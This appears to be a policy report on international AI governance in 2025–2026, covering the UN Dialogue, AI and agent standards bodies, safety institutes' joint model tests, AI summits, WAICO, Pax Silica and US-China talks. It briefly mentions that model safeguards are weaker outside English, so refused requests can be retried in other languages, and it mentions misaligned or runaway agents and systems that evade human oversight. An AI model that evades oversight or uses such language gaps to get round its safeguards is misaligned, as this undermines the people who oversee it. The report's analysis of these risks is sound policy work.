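The clearest delay came before the Panel and the Dialogue existed. Governments promised both in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024, but took until August 2025 to agree on the details. Their negotiations, partly over the Panel's independence, took up about half of the 22 months between the Compact and the first Dialogue in July 2026. The agencies then screened the candidates for the Panel, ran six months of consultations and got the first report out before the Dialogue met. They may have lost some weeks to disagreements with each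 other, but they kept to the timetable.

The change in US policy is strong evidence that governments matter more than overlap among UN bodies. The US sponsored resolutions on AI at the ITU in 2022 and 2024. It also voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024, but in 2025 it joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in voting against a similar one. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American explanation that the text risked leading to a global governance regime. The US government changed in January 2025, while the UN bodies stayed much the same. The ITU's AI programme did grow, and the US may have been reacting to that in Doha. But that growth can't explain the vote on military AI, because that subject belongs to the UN's disarmament office.

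Senior UN figures also blame governments. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, said in July that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate, according to Stokel-Walker. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible". UN officials have an interest in blaming member states, but the American votes support their account.

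If governments merged the AI staff of the ITU, UNESCO and ODET into one office, the US would presumably still object to global governance, and most governments would still want capacity-building first. The merged office would save some meetings and could publish one list of projects with one coordinator, but it would have no more power to limit a dangerous system than the three bodies have now.

It is harder to tell where the emphasis on capacity-building came from. The ITU and UNESCO coordinated the Dialogue, and both can offer training programmes and raise money for them. Their staff could have encouraged governments to ask for what the agencies already offer. But companies, academics and civil society took part in the same consultation and mostly put safety first. If the agencies had steered the answers, they would probably have steered those groups too, unless they influenced governments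 in private.

Rivalry could also have kept a difficult subject off the Dialogue's agenda. Any evidence would be in early drafts of the programme and in the joint secretariat's correspondence. Participants in the Global Network Initiative's meeting straight after the Dialogue asked for more openness about how the organisers had shaped the agenda.

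## Do AI standards bodies duplicate or divide the work?

The ITU also writes AI standards, as do several bodies outside the UN. If their standards for testing or controlling advanced AI were incompatible, developers could pick the easiest, so it matters whether these bodies are dividing the work or duplicating it.

### Who writes them, and for what use

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint AI subcommittee, SC 42. Its standards mostly cover how organisations manage AI. ISO/IEC 22989 defines terms, ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management system that an outside auditor can certify. A certificate shows that a company has procedures for finding and handling risks, but not that any particular model is safe.

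ITU-T concentrates on networks, media and security. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, has standards on subjects such as ethical design and the transparency of autonomous systems. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. These have more legal force than most because, once the European Commission has accepted one, regulators presume that a company following it meets the matching requirements of the Act.

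The US standards agency, NIST, publishes its own guidance, including a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, and its AI centre, CAISI, tests models. Tanner and colleagues report that CAISI agreed in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and that it had made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024.

A bank could use several AI standards and frameworks at once. It might use NIST's framework to list its risks, get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to reassure customers, and follow the European standards for a credit-scoring system it uses in the EU. The bank would waste effort documenting many of the same precautions more than once, but following one standard wouldn't stop it from following the others.

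### What the ITU's 470 publications cover

In a March 2026 report to its Council, the ITU said it had over 470 AI standards and related publications, published or in development. The table lists what its standards sector works on, based on that report, with a rough judgement of how relevant each group's work is to advanced AI risks.

| ITU-T study group | Main AI work | Relevance to advanced AI risks |
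|---|---|---|
| SG2 | Using AI to run telecommunications networks | Very little |
| SG5 | The environmental impact of AI | None |
| SG11 | AI tools for signalling and network tests; monitoring of AI | Little |
| SG12 | Predicting the quality of speech and network services | None |
| SG13 | AI in future networks, including agents; a benchmark for generative AI in telecommunications | Little |
| SG17 | Security of AI systems and agents | Some |
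| SG20 | AI in cities | None |
| SG21 | Image compression, other media and robots; benchmarks | Some, through benchmarks |

SG21 alone has more than 150 AI-related Recommendations, about a third of the total. Most of the relevant work is in ITU-T Study Group 17 (SG17), the security group. Its *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026), a formal message to the IETF, lists 25 work items on AI agents. The group's *Executive Summary* (2026) of its June meeting includes at least four more on large models and on evaluating AI security, one of which gives guidelines for security benchmarks.

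If all 29 items count as relevant, they make up about 6% of the ITU's total. That count is generous, because the 25 agent items include security for public health services and for 6G networks. Only one of the 29, a planned technical report on controls for "emergent, misaligned and multi-objective behaviours", is clearly about AI systems that behave in ways their designers didn't intend. It draws on the safety documents that developers publish with their most capable models. Other study groups may have a few relevant texts, but the relevant share is probably well under a tenth.

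Totals like this also depend on what people count as an AI standard. StandICT.eu, a European catalogue, files a 2012 ITU text on protecting people indoors from lightning under "Artificial Intelligence". That isn't the ITU's own list, but it shows that a text with this label can have little to do with AI. The number of standards a body publishes is also a poor measure of its influence. SC 42 has published far fewer AI standards than the ITU, but companies get certified to ISO/IEC 42001.

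### Standards for AI agents

The bodies overlap most on AI agents. RIPE Labs' *Birds of a Feather at IETF 126 Vienna* describes a rush of competing protocols for connecting agents to each other and to tools. Edwards (2026) calls it a land grab in *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*. Two of the best known protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created to connect agents to tools such as databases, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google created to let agents pass tasks to each other. The Linux Foundation, an industry body for open-source projects, now hosts both.

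Suppose an employee asks an AI agent to book a business trip for under $600. The agent has to find the airline's booking service, prove its identity, show that the employee has allowed it to spend the money, and exchange messages with the service to complete the booking. Different groups are working on each of these steps.

| Job | IETF | ITU-T | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the service | DAWN, a new group on agent discovery | No obvious equivalent in SG17's list | Proposals for an agent name service |
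| Prove which program is running | WIMSE, a group on the identity of running software | SG17's identity items | SPIFFE, an industry standard already in use |
| Show what the user has allowed | OAuth, which gives software limited access to an account | Parts of the same SG17 items | The OpenID Foundation |
| Exchange messages and keep track of the task | agentproto, a proposed group | SG21's framework for agent interoperability | MCP, A2A and a W3C community group |
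| Guard against attacks | Security rules in each protocol | SG17's security requirements | Companies' own safeguards |

Most of these standards efforts cover different layers of one system. The IETF charter *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) limits the DAWN group to finding agents and leaves managing their identities to others. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (2026), Heather Flanagan, a specialist in identity standards, compared the IETF's work with that of the W3C, which writes standards for the web, and found less direct duplication than readers might expect. For example, one IETF group lets publishers state whether AI developers may train on their pages, but leaves checking which crawler is visiting to another IETF group.

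Debora Comparin of Thales, who now chairs an ITU group on trust and identity for agents, presented ITU slides that similarly describe identity as layered. An agent could at once have an OAuth identifier, a lasting name, an Internet address and a WIMSE or SPIFFE identity for the running copy.

### Where agent standards could conflict

A real conflict is most likely over identity. SG17 has six work items on agent identity, and two of them use decentralised identity, in which an agent carries signed credentials that others can check without asking one central provider. If an airline accepted only OAuth tokens, an agent with only a decentralised credential couldn't log in. A gateway could translate between the two systems, but if news of a cancelled credential reached it late, a rogue agent could keep its access for longer.

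The two sides could also disagree about what an agent should reveal. SG17's planned data model would tie an agent's identity to whoever controls it. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) argues that a service can often check an agent's authority without learning who gave it. Flanagan also worries about identifiers that would let companies link a person's activities across different services. If a service had to record who controls an agent and the agent's protocol hid that information, the service and the agent couldn't work together, even with the same data format. SG17 may avoid this problem, since another of its items calls for privacy-preserving disclosure.

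Standards for agent messages could also conflict. Engineers at a July 2026 IETF session proposed a protocol that would track an agent's task across interruptions, so that a user could cancel a hotel but keep the flight. According to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), a participant pointed out that A2A already has identifiers for tasks and their context. Another noted that the next version of MCP removes its own sessions. If the new protocol recorded the hotel as cancelled while A2A still listed it as active, the agent would have conflicting records. The two protocols would work together if the IETF defined only how to pass A2A's identifiers between networks. In an earlier message to a W3C mailing list, Raggett expected the IETF group to use existing protocols such as A2A.

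Some of the overlap is within organisations. In *Assembly Required*, Lombardo recalls IETF groups taking different approaches to agents at a meeting in Montreal, before people began combining existing standards. At the IETF's San Francisco meeting in November 2026, participants were still discussing whether an OAuth identifier stands for a piece of software or for one running copy of it. The ITU has a similar problem. SG21 wrote its own framework for agent interoperability, and Management Company Elixir's *Proposed reply to SG21 liaison statement on Recommendation ITU-T F.748.93* (2026) offered SG17 a draft response to it.

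Dividing the work can also leave gaps. At the July session, Naveed Ihsanullah said that an audit of an agent is useful only if someone can identify who was responsible for its actions. The proposal left identity to WIMSE and OAuth, but their credentials expire and may not record a lasting owner. Another participant objected that the draft charter excluded the security of agents' behaviour. With advanced AI, having no recorded owner could be worse than having two competing formats, because nobody would know whom to contact about a runaway agent. SG17's planned "accountability manifest", which would link an agent to its operator's stated intentions, might help if other protocols carried it.

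### Who could settle it?

No body has authority over all the others. The chairs of the July session said their group could refer to MCP and A2A and coordinate with them, but couldn't direct them. Control of a registry gave the IETF leverage over the MPLS code point, but it would help less here because other bodies can add their own fields to the main OAuth registries if they publish a specification and the IETF's reviewers accept it.

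The companies that run popular agents and websites will therefore probably decide the outcome. At the July session, people voted 154 to 51 to form a group and 158 to 30 that the IETF was the right place for the work, but 124 to 38 that the proposed scope was wrong. Only 42 were willing to implement the protocols, compared with 137 who were willing to write or review drafts, which is a warning sign for the project.

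The companies don't seem to be split by country this time. Engineers from Cisco and Huawei, which were on opposite sides over MPLS, both presented parts of the proposal, as did people from Nokia, China Mobile and Alibaba. Other Chinese companies are working at the ITU, where China Telecom and ZTE are revising a text on autonomous agents and China Unicom is revising one on agents' data (ITU-T, 2026). A study group leader told TelecomTV that the US, Canada and the UK had helped China to set up its AI work items (*What's the point of the ITU in cybersecurity?*).

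There is still some competition for turf. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs SG17, told the July session that it should use the ITU's work and not redo what others were doing on identity. But SG17 had itself approved 17 new items on agents the month before. Across all subjects, it approved 71 of the 78 new items that members proposed, and its summary lists this 91% rate under "Quality". An IETF engineer might reasonably take the rate as evidence that SG17 rarely turns work away. SG17's request to the IETF also included "ways to align the leadership of the two organizations", which goes well beyond avoiding duplicate standards.

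### Testing advanced models

ITU-T and the government AI institutes both work on testing, but they mostly produce different things. ITU-T's SG21 has been working on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method that let different people compare models in the same way. A workshop in July 2026 built on that work, and SG13 and SG17 have their own benchmark projects. The institutes try to find out what a model can do when a skilled person tests its limits, so they change the tools and instructions as they learn about its weaknesses.

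Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a test network on each independent attempt. A benchmark that allows one attempt will usually record a failure, while an institute that allows ten has a 65% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Both results are correct, but a regulator who treated the benchmark as proof of safety would be making a serious mistake.

The two methods could complement each other. ITU-T could standardise how testers report choices such as the number of attempts, and the institutes could follow that format while keeping dangerous test questions secret. But ITU-T has no equivalent of CAISI's agreements for access to unreleased models.

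The two would conflict if governments accepted either kind of test for the same decision, because developers could choose the fixed benchmark. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

Evaluators could still divide into separate groups. At the ITU's July summit, a Chinese research academy invited organisations around the world to pool their tests and evaluation staff. The institutes' network has no Chinese member. If the pool and the network published their methods, outsiders could compare them, but each group would probably keep its most sensitive tests private.

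Duplication can happen within one government too. The US executive order of June 2026 gave the Treasury and two security agencies the lead on early access to frontier models and left NIST with an advisory role. Tanner and colleagues say it isn't clear whether this scheme will connect to CAISI's evaluations or run alongside them. An international agreement on testing methods couldn't prevent duplication between US agencies.

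### Databases, letters and shared texts

The ITU, ISO and IEC coordinate through the World Standards Cooperation, which has organised two international AI standards summits. The second, held in Seoul in December 2025, adopted a joint statement. The three bodies have also worked together on detecting deepfakes. But the partnership is poorly suited to resolving the disputes over agents, because the IETF, the W3C and the Linux Foundation aren't members.

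ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* explains that the ITU set up its shared catalogue of AI standards with IEEE, the IETF and the UK-based AI Standards Hub. The catalogue covered over 700 standards and reports in July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025), and ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database* now gives a figure of more than 870. People can search it by industry, by the human activity that AI takes over, and by application.

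The catalogue can help an engineer find out whether a standard already exists, but it doesn't show whether two standards are compatible. The ITU planned a committee of contributing bodies to oversee the catalogue, but the committee's described tasks were governance and updates, not settling disputes over content.

Liaison statements, the formal letters that standards bodies send each other, can deal with specific overlaps. In November 2025 ITU-T Study Group 17's *LS on SG17 AI For Good AI Security Workshop Report and Presentations* (2025) gave the IETF 19 days to comment on its work on AI security. SG17 wrote again in June 2026, describing the scope of each new item on agents and asking the IETF's leaders to consider making a table of overlaps. It proposed that a common approach to identity start from ITU-T's *Terminology and design guidelines for Agentic AI identity management*, which isn't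 due until December 2027.

ITU-T and the IETF made contact much earlier here than in the T-MPLS case. Still, SG17 asked about overlaps after its members had approved the new items, and the IETF had to do much of the work of finding them. Several supporting documents were open only to people with ITU-T accounts. ITU-T says the IETF replied on 1 September, but the ITU also restricts access to its copy of the reply, *LS/i/r on Agentic AI, prior and after the SG17 5th plenary* (2026). These restrictions make it hard for an outside engineer to check whether the two bodies agree on anything.

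Using the same text in both bodies is a stronger remedy. ITU-T and ISO/IEC have long published common standards on digital certificates, and they still update them together. In June, ITU-T's SG17 moved towards approving the OpenID Foundation's FAPI 2.0 security profile, a stricter way of using OAuth. This avoids a rival standard if the ITU keeps its copy up to date, but otherwise companies could end up with two versions under different names.

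### Why the European standards are late

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. They missed the April 2025 deadline. The EU has since postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and the shortage of standards was one of the main reasons.

Rivalry may have slowed the work somewhat. SC 42 already had standards on risk and management, and the European committee had to decide what it could reuse. Many companies wanted to use the international texts to avoid following two sets of rules. Experts who followed both committees also had less time for each.

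The problem with reusing ISO/IEC standards for the AI Act was mostly their content. Those standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act is about harm to people's health, safety and rights. A company could manage risks to its own objectives well and still harm a job applicant whom its software unfairly rejected. Putting SC 42 and the European committee in one organisation wouldn't have removed this difference.

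There is better evidence that the task was difficult and the schedule unrealistic. The Commission gave the whole job to one joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, so no other body could take the work away or publish a competing version with the same legal effect. The committee began before the Act was final and had to turn general duties such as "robustness" into requirements that an inspector could check in very different products. ISO says its standards usually take about three years, but the Commission allowed 23 months. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed that some delayed drafts could skip a final vote, which suggests that their own procedures were also slowing the work.

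The EU produced its rules for the most capable models faster by avoiding this process. Independent experts wrote a code of practice that covers loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. They published it in July 2025, about nine months after starting and two months late. The code was quicker partly because it asks developers to use the best available tests without specifying them. Someone still has to develop those tests, and a lead standards body would probably find that work just as hard.

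## Do summits, safety institutes and new organisations compete for the same governments?

Unlike standards bodies, which need engineers, summits and new organisations need governments to take part, and few governments can join them all. The AI summits are the best place to look first for competition, because severe risks dominated the first summit in 2023 but were a minor subject at the fourth in 2026.

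### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to keep studying the risks together, but to little else. A smaller group of ten countries and the EU also agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release. China wasn't in that group, so the testing work was limited to like-minded states from the beginning.

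The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced the strongest promises of the series. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to define the level at which a model's risks became intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below that level. The EU and 27 countries signed a ministerial statement about shared risk thresholds, which mentioned chemical and biological weapons and systems that evade human oversight. China took part in the ministers' meeting but didn't sign.

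The companies had promised to publish their safety policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By March, 20 companies had made the pledge, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 that had published a policy.

About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The statement treated safety as one aim among several and contained no new thresholds or deadlines. The US and the UK refused to sign, for almost opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the AI future wouldn't be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The British government complained that the text lacked practical detail on governance and didn't deal properly with national security.

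At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations, including the US, the UK and China, endorsed the declaration, the widest agreement of the series. The declaration promoted voluntary projects and created no obligations, so the US could sign it in the same week that a White House adviser rejected global governance of AI. One of the seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI. Leading companies also made new voluntary commitments to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages.

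### Did a wider agenda push safety out?

Competition from a rival organisation can't explain why the summit agenda widened, because the agenda widened first. In 2024, France chose five themes for the Paris summit, including jobs, culture and public-interest AI. China didn't propose WAICO until July 2025, and the UN's Global Dialogue didn't exist until that August. France also chose its themes before Donald Trump's election in November 2024, so the new US government didn't cause the widening either, though it made a strong safety text in Paris much less likely.

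Hosts had reasons to widen the agenda. President Macron used the Paris summit to announce about €109 billion of investment in French AI. A host that wants investment, or attendance from dozens of developing countries, will find it hard to focus a summit on the dangers of models that mostly come from American companies. Many governments would also rather talk about access and training, as their submissions to the UN Dialogue later showed.

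A wider agenda doesn't have to displace safety. The Seoul summit had already added innovation and inclusion to the programme and still produced the promises on thresholds. Its co-hosts, South Korea and the UK, wanted those promises, and so did the US government of the time. By the Paris summit, no large government was both willing to push for more and able to win Washington's support. The loss of sponsors probably weakened the focus on safety as much as the extra subjects did.

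This partly supports the view that states cause the problem. It also shows that a forum can lose a difficult subject without losing members to a competitor. The number of signatories roughly tripled between the Bletchley Park and New Delhi summits.

### The network of institutes

The institutes' network also came out of the Seoul summit, and has kept more of its original purpose. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members then were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, and the UK institute still lists the same ten.

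The institutes' names have changed more than the network's membership. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and said it would concentrate on crime and national security instead of bias or free speech. In June the US turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department told CAISI to work on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules. The network then dropped "safety" from its name too.

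These changes were substantive, since they removed some subjects and gave CAISI a commercial role. But most of the subjects that remained concern severe risks. A government that dislikes the word "safety" can still want to know whether a model would help someone attack its power grid.

The network has run three joint tests. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it made things up when answering from a given text. None of these areas is especially dangerous, but the purpose was to learn how to run a test together and how small differences in method affect a score.

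The second test checked whether safeguards work outside English. The institutes put harmful requests to two open models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. An AI model graded the answers, and people who knew the languages reviewed the grades. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. The automatic grader made enough mistakes that the testers still needed human reviewers. Weaker safeguards in other languages matter for severe risks because someone whose request fails in English can try again in another language.

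The third test, on agents, included hacking tasks. It confirmed that settings such as the number of attempts affect the results. The testers also had to read the records of what each agent did. An agent might fail a hacking task because of a broken tool, for example, and the score alone would make that look like a lack of ability.

So the tests now focus more on advanced AI risks than they did before, while the summits focus less on them. The network has also agreed on guidance for testing, and the US has remained a member despite its government's hostility to global governance. This suggests that narrow technical work survived the political change better than the summits did.

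The comparison is a bit unfair to the summits, though, because a government gives up much less by sharing test methods than by accepting a limit. The joint tests mainly improved methods. They weren't used to decide whether a company could release a model, and the institutes that examine unreleased models do so under their own agreements with developers. No one knows whether the network would survive if its members had to give a joint verdict that hurt an American company.

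China is the other obvious gap in the network. Several Chinese research institutions formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, and presented it in Paris in February 2025, but it isn't a member. The government network that studies dangerous capabilities most closely therefore has no formal way to compare results with the country that makes the best open models.

### What WAICO can do

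WAICO, by contrast, has many members but has so far done little technical work on severe risks. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more followed at the end of the month. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists the eight as Dominica, Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a total of 38 by 19 August.

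Signing the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organisation doesn't complete the process of joining. Russia's government accepted the agreement in November, after China's legislature had ratified it, and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing (Kazakov, 2026, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*). The organisation was still preparing for full operations when China ratified.

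The clearest account of its voting rules is *Интеллектуальное большинство* by Anna Sytnik (2026), a member of a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of emerging economies. She explains that each member has one vote in the Council, and that a two-thirds majority decides if members can't reach consensus. With 38 members all voting, 26 could pass a decision over China's objection and 13 could block one. China therefore has no formal veto, but it hosts the headquarters and has by far the strongest AI industry of any member, so other members will often have good reasons to go along with it.

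SESEC notes that the Council can also create working groups and admit observers, including non-member states and other international organisations. Members could therefore start a group on testing dangerous models without rewriting the agreement, and the UN or even the US could observe. But the published descriptions mention no power to inspect data centres, license developers or punish a member. Sytnik adds that WAICO covers only civilian uses. A model that finds weaknesses in software can serve a security company or an army, so this boundary could be hard to apply to some of the most dangerous systems.

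WAICO supports the UN but operates independently of it. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls WAICO an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), in China Economic Review, describes it as an attempt to shape technology governance outside the UN system. Both descriptions can be right, because WAICO has made support for the UN one of its three priorities, but the General Assembly doesn't set WAICO's budget or choose its staff.

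UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, which gave WAICO some standing. At the Shanghai conference, he also called for common, mutually recognised standards on model testing, risk identification and liability, according to Caixin Global (2026). WAICO could help spread such standards among its members, most of which are outside the institutes' network.

### Beijing's case and its critics

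China presents WAICO as a correction to an unfair system. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, calls it a response to developing countries' demand for help in closing the digital divide. In Shanghai, President Xi Jinping contrasted a "solo performance" by one country with a "symphony of international cooperation". China Today's *From solo to symphony* (2026) expands this comparison into a general defence of the organisation.

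Part of this case is strong. Most of WAICO's members had no vote on the Seoul commitments and no seat at the G7, and many will use models they had no part in making. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had been making progress in Southeast Asia through training and technical help, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Chinese companies also release many of their models openly, so poorer countries can use them straight away.

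Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. If WAICO's other 37 members took all of them, each would get an average of about 27 a year, and countries outside WAICO can presumably apply too. That could make a difference in Lesotho, but the programme is small for an organisation whose members have close to half the world's population.

Critics doubt that WAICO offers much more than Chinese influence. In the closed discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, speakers called it more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They also said, wrongly, that few African countries had joined. Ten of the 29 founding members and three of the eight later ones were African. Their point about commitments is stronger. SESEC asks whether WAICO's open structure will lead to real pluralism or just to members adopting Chinese-led standards, and nobody can answer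 that until WAICO has a programme of work.

Ludovika, a Hungarian university publication, objects that public statements about WAICO barely mention human rights. It also notes that India has not joined, although the other large BRICS countries have, and gives Pakistan as one reason. India's absence weakens WAICO's claim to speak for the developing world.

For advanced AI risks, the idea of "digital sovereignty" may matter more than whether these bodies compete for governments. In a paper submitted to a UN security meeting in July, China argued that all countries may "independently choose their paths" in developing digital technology. Stanciuc regards this as the doctrine behind WAICO. A government could cite it to refuse foreign inspectors or limits on AI training. But the United States also refuses outside control over its AI companies, so WAICO didn't create this obstacle.

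WAICO hasn't started any safety work, so it isn't yet taking any away from other bodies. It also isn't yet a case of contested multilateralism, because it hasn't adopted rules that conflict with another body's. SESEC compares it with the Global Partnership on AI, which works under the OECD. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both.

### Pax Silica and the demand to choose

The US State Department launched Pax Silica, its initiative on supply chains from minerals to chips, in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Tanner and colleagues report that a second summit in June 2026 brought the number of signatories to 24. Italy and others have since joined. At the June summit, the US and 34 other countries also signed a separate statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

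Neither text is about severe risks. Participants in the closed discussion questioned what Pax Silica had to offer, since it had published no framework or roadmap. Many of its members mainly wanted reassurance that they would keep access to the best American models, because the US government had delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

One Pax Silica project could be useful for safety by accident. The State Department plans a digital platform, with a pilot at Panama's ports, that would confirm where shipments of chips and other AI equipment come from and speed them through customs. If governments agreed to limit the training of dangerous models, inspectors would need to know where large numbers of advanced chips were. A shipping record made by American partners might provide some of that information, but China would have little reason to trust it.

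Pax Silica and WAICO could have coexisted easily, because one is about supply chains and the other mostly about training and access. But in August, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported that Washington was preparing to make its partners choose, and had drafted a letter to the signatories of the June statement. China Money Network's *United States Urges Countries to Choose Sides in Global AI Race* (2026) explains that countries aligning with China's framework could not be part of Pax Silica, and that Kazakhstan's membership of both groups had caused concern in Washington. It isn't clear whether the State Department sent the letter.

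Kazakhstan shows why governments might resist choosing a side. It joined Pax Silica on 26 June, signed the WAICO agreement less than three weeks later, and offered to host WAICO's office for Central Asia. It has minerals that the US wants and a long border with China. In *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, Shkurti Özdemir (2026) argues that states won't choose a side because AI power comes from managing many dependencies, from critical minerals to legal norms. That seems right for countries in Kazakhstan's position, though a country that needed American chips badly enough might side with the US.

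If the US forced Kazakhstan to leave one of the two groups, safety work would suffer little direct harm, since neither group does much of it. The greater danger is that the US would apply the same rule to other countries. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the institutes' network, and if the US objected to that too, the network could lose its only African member and its one link to WAICO.

### The G7 process

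The G7 has done more on advanced AI than Pax Silica, though its leaders seem to have lost interest. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, it began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced systems. The code asks them to look for dangers such as help with biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and models that copy themselves. Since 2025 the OECD has collected companies' reports on how they apply the code.

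Officials updated the reporting scheme in May 2026 to draw on more kinds of data. A month later the G7 leaders met in Évian, France, and adopted nine declarations. According to Tanner and colleagues, the leaders didn't mention the Hiroshima process in their texts. Their discussions of AI focused on child safety, supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure, and the heads of several AI companies joined them for lunch.

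In the institutes' network too, specialists went on improving a scheme after their leaders had moved on. A technical scheme can last quite a long time like this, but a company that stopped filing reports would face little pressure if presidents and prime ministers had forgotten the reports existed.

France invited India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt to Évian. A month later, Brazil and Kenya signed the WAICO agreement. They evidently saw no contradiction in attending a Western summit and then joining a Chinese-led organisation.

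### Who belongs to what

The table shows some of the states that connect the groups, along with the largest powers. It uses SESEC's list of 37 WAICO members, so it leaves out whichever state became the 38th.

| | Bletchley declaration | Institutes' network | G7 | Pax Silica | WAICO | G20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
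| European Union | Yes | Yes | Takes part | Yes | No | Yes |
| UK | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only through the EU | No | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Observer | No | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Guest in 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |
| India | Yes | No | Guest in 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Brazil | Yes | No | Guest in 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |
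| Indonesia | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | Guest in 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| Kazakhstan | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Russia | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Both the US and China?** | **Yes** | **No** | **No** | **No** | **No** | **Yes** |

These groups mostly don't compete for the same governments. Seven of the network's ten members are also in Pax Silica, and only one, Kenya, is in WAICO. Kazakhstan is the only state on SESEC's list that has joined Pax Silica. The groups compete mainly for a fairly small number of countries in the middle, such as Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Kazakhstan, none of which builds models as capable as the best American or Chinese ones.

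Competition for these countries could still make a global agreement harder. Several participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise worried that Pax Silica and WAICO together would encourage people to see AI governance as a choice between two blocs. A country that depends on one bloc for chips or training may then avoid proposals that would annoy that bloc, even sensible ones about safety.

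The bigger problem, shown in the bottom row, is that none of the four groups in the middle columns includes both the United States and China, so none of them could agree on limits that bind both countries. The two governments have to meet elsewhere, either directly or in a broad forum such as the UN or the G20.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and published no joint result. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no way to verify this, but it is one of the few joint statements the two countries have made on a severe AI risk. Each country also supported the other's UN resolution on AI in 2024.

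Contacts between the United States and China slowed after the change of government in Washington. In July 2026, the two countries presented rival approaches at the UN Dialogue while preparing for their first official AI talks under Trump, according to The Next Web. AI was a major topic when Xi visited the White House in September.

The American and Chinese governments seem able to discuss the dangers of AI even while competing to recruit members to rival organisations. They began planning their talks the same month China launched WAICO, and the White House visit came about a month after news of the American letter.

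It is less certain what the US and China could agree on. Participants in the closed discussion thought the UN was unlikely to achieve much that autumn unless the two countries first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models and how to report risks to the financial system. These are good candidates because neither country would have to slow its own developers, and each could lose a great deal if the other kept quiet about a serious incident.

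### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four subjects for the compact: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

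The G20 has some advantages over the other groups. It includes the US, China, the whole G7 and five of WAICO's members, and it is small enough for leaders to negotiate in one room. It also has no permanent secretariat, so no staff would have a budget or programme to defend. In 2019 it set a useful precedent by endorsing AI principles drawn from the OECD's, which gave them China's support even though China isn't an OECD member.

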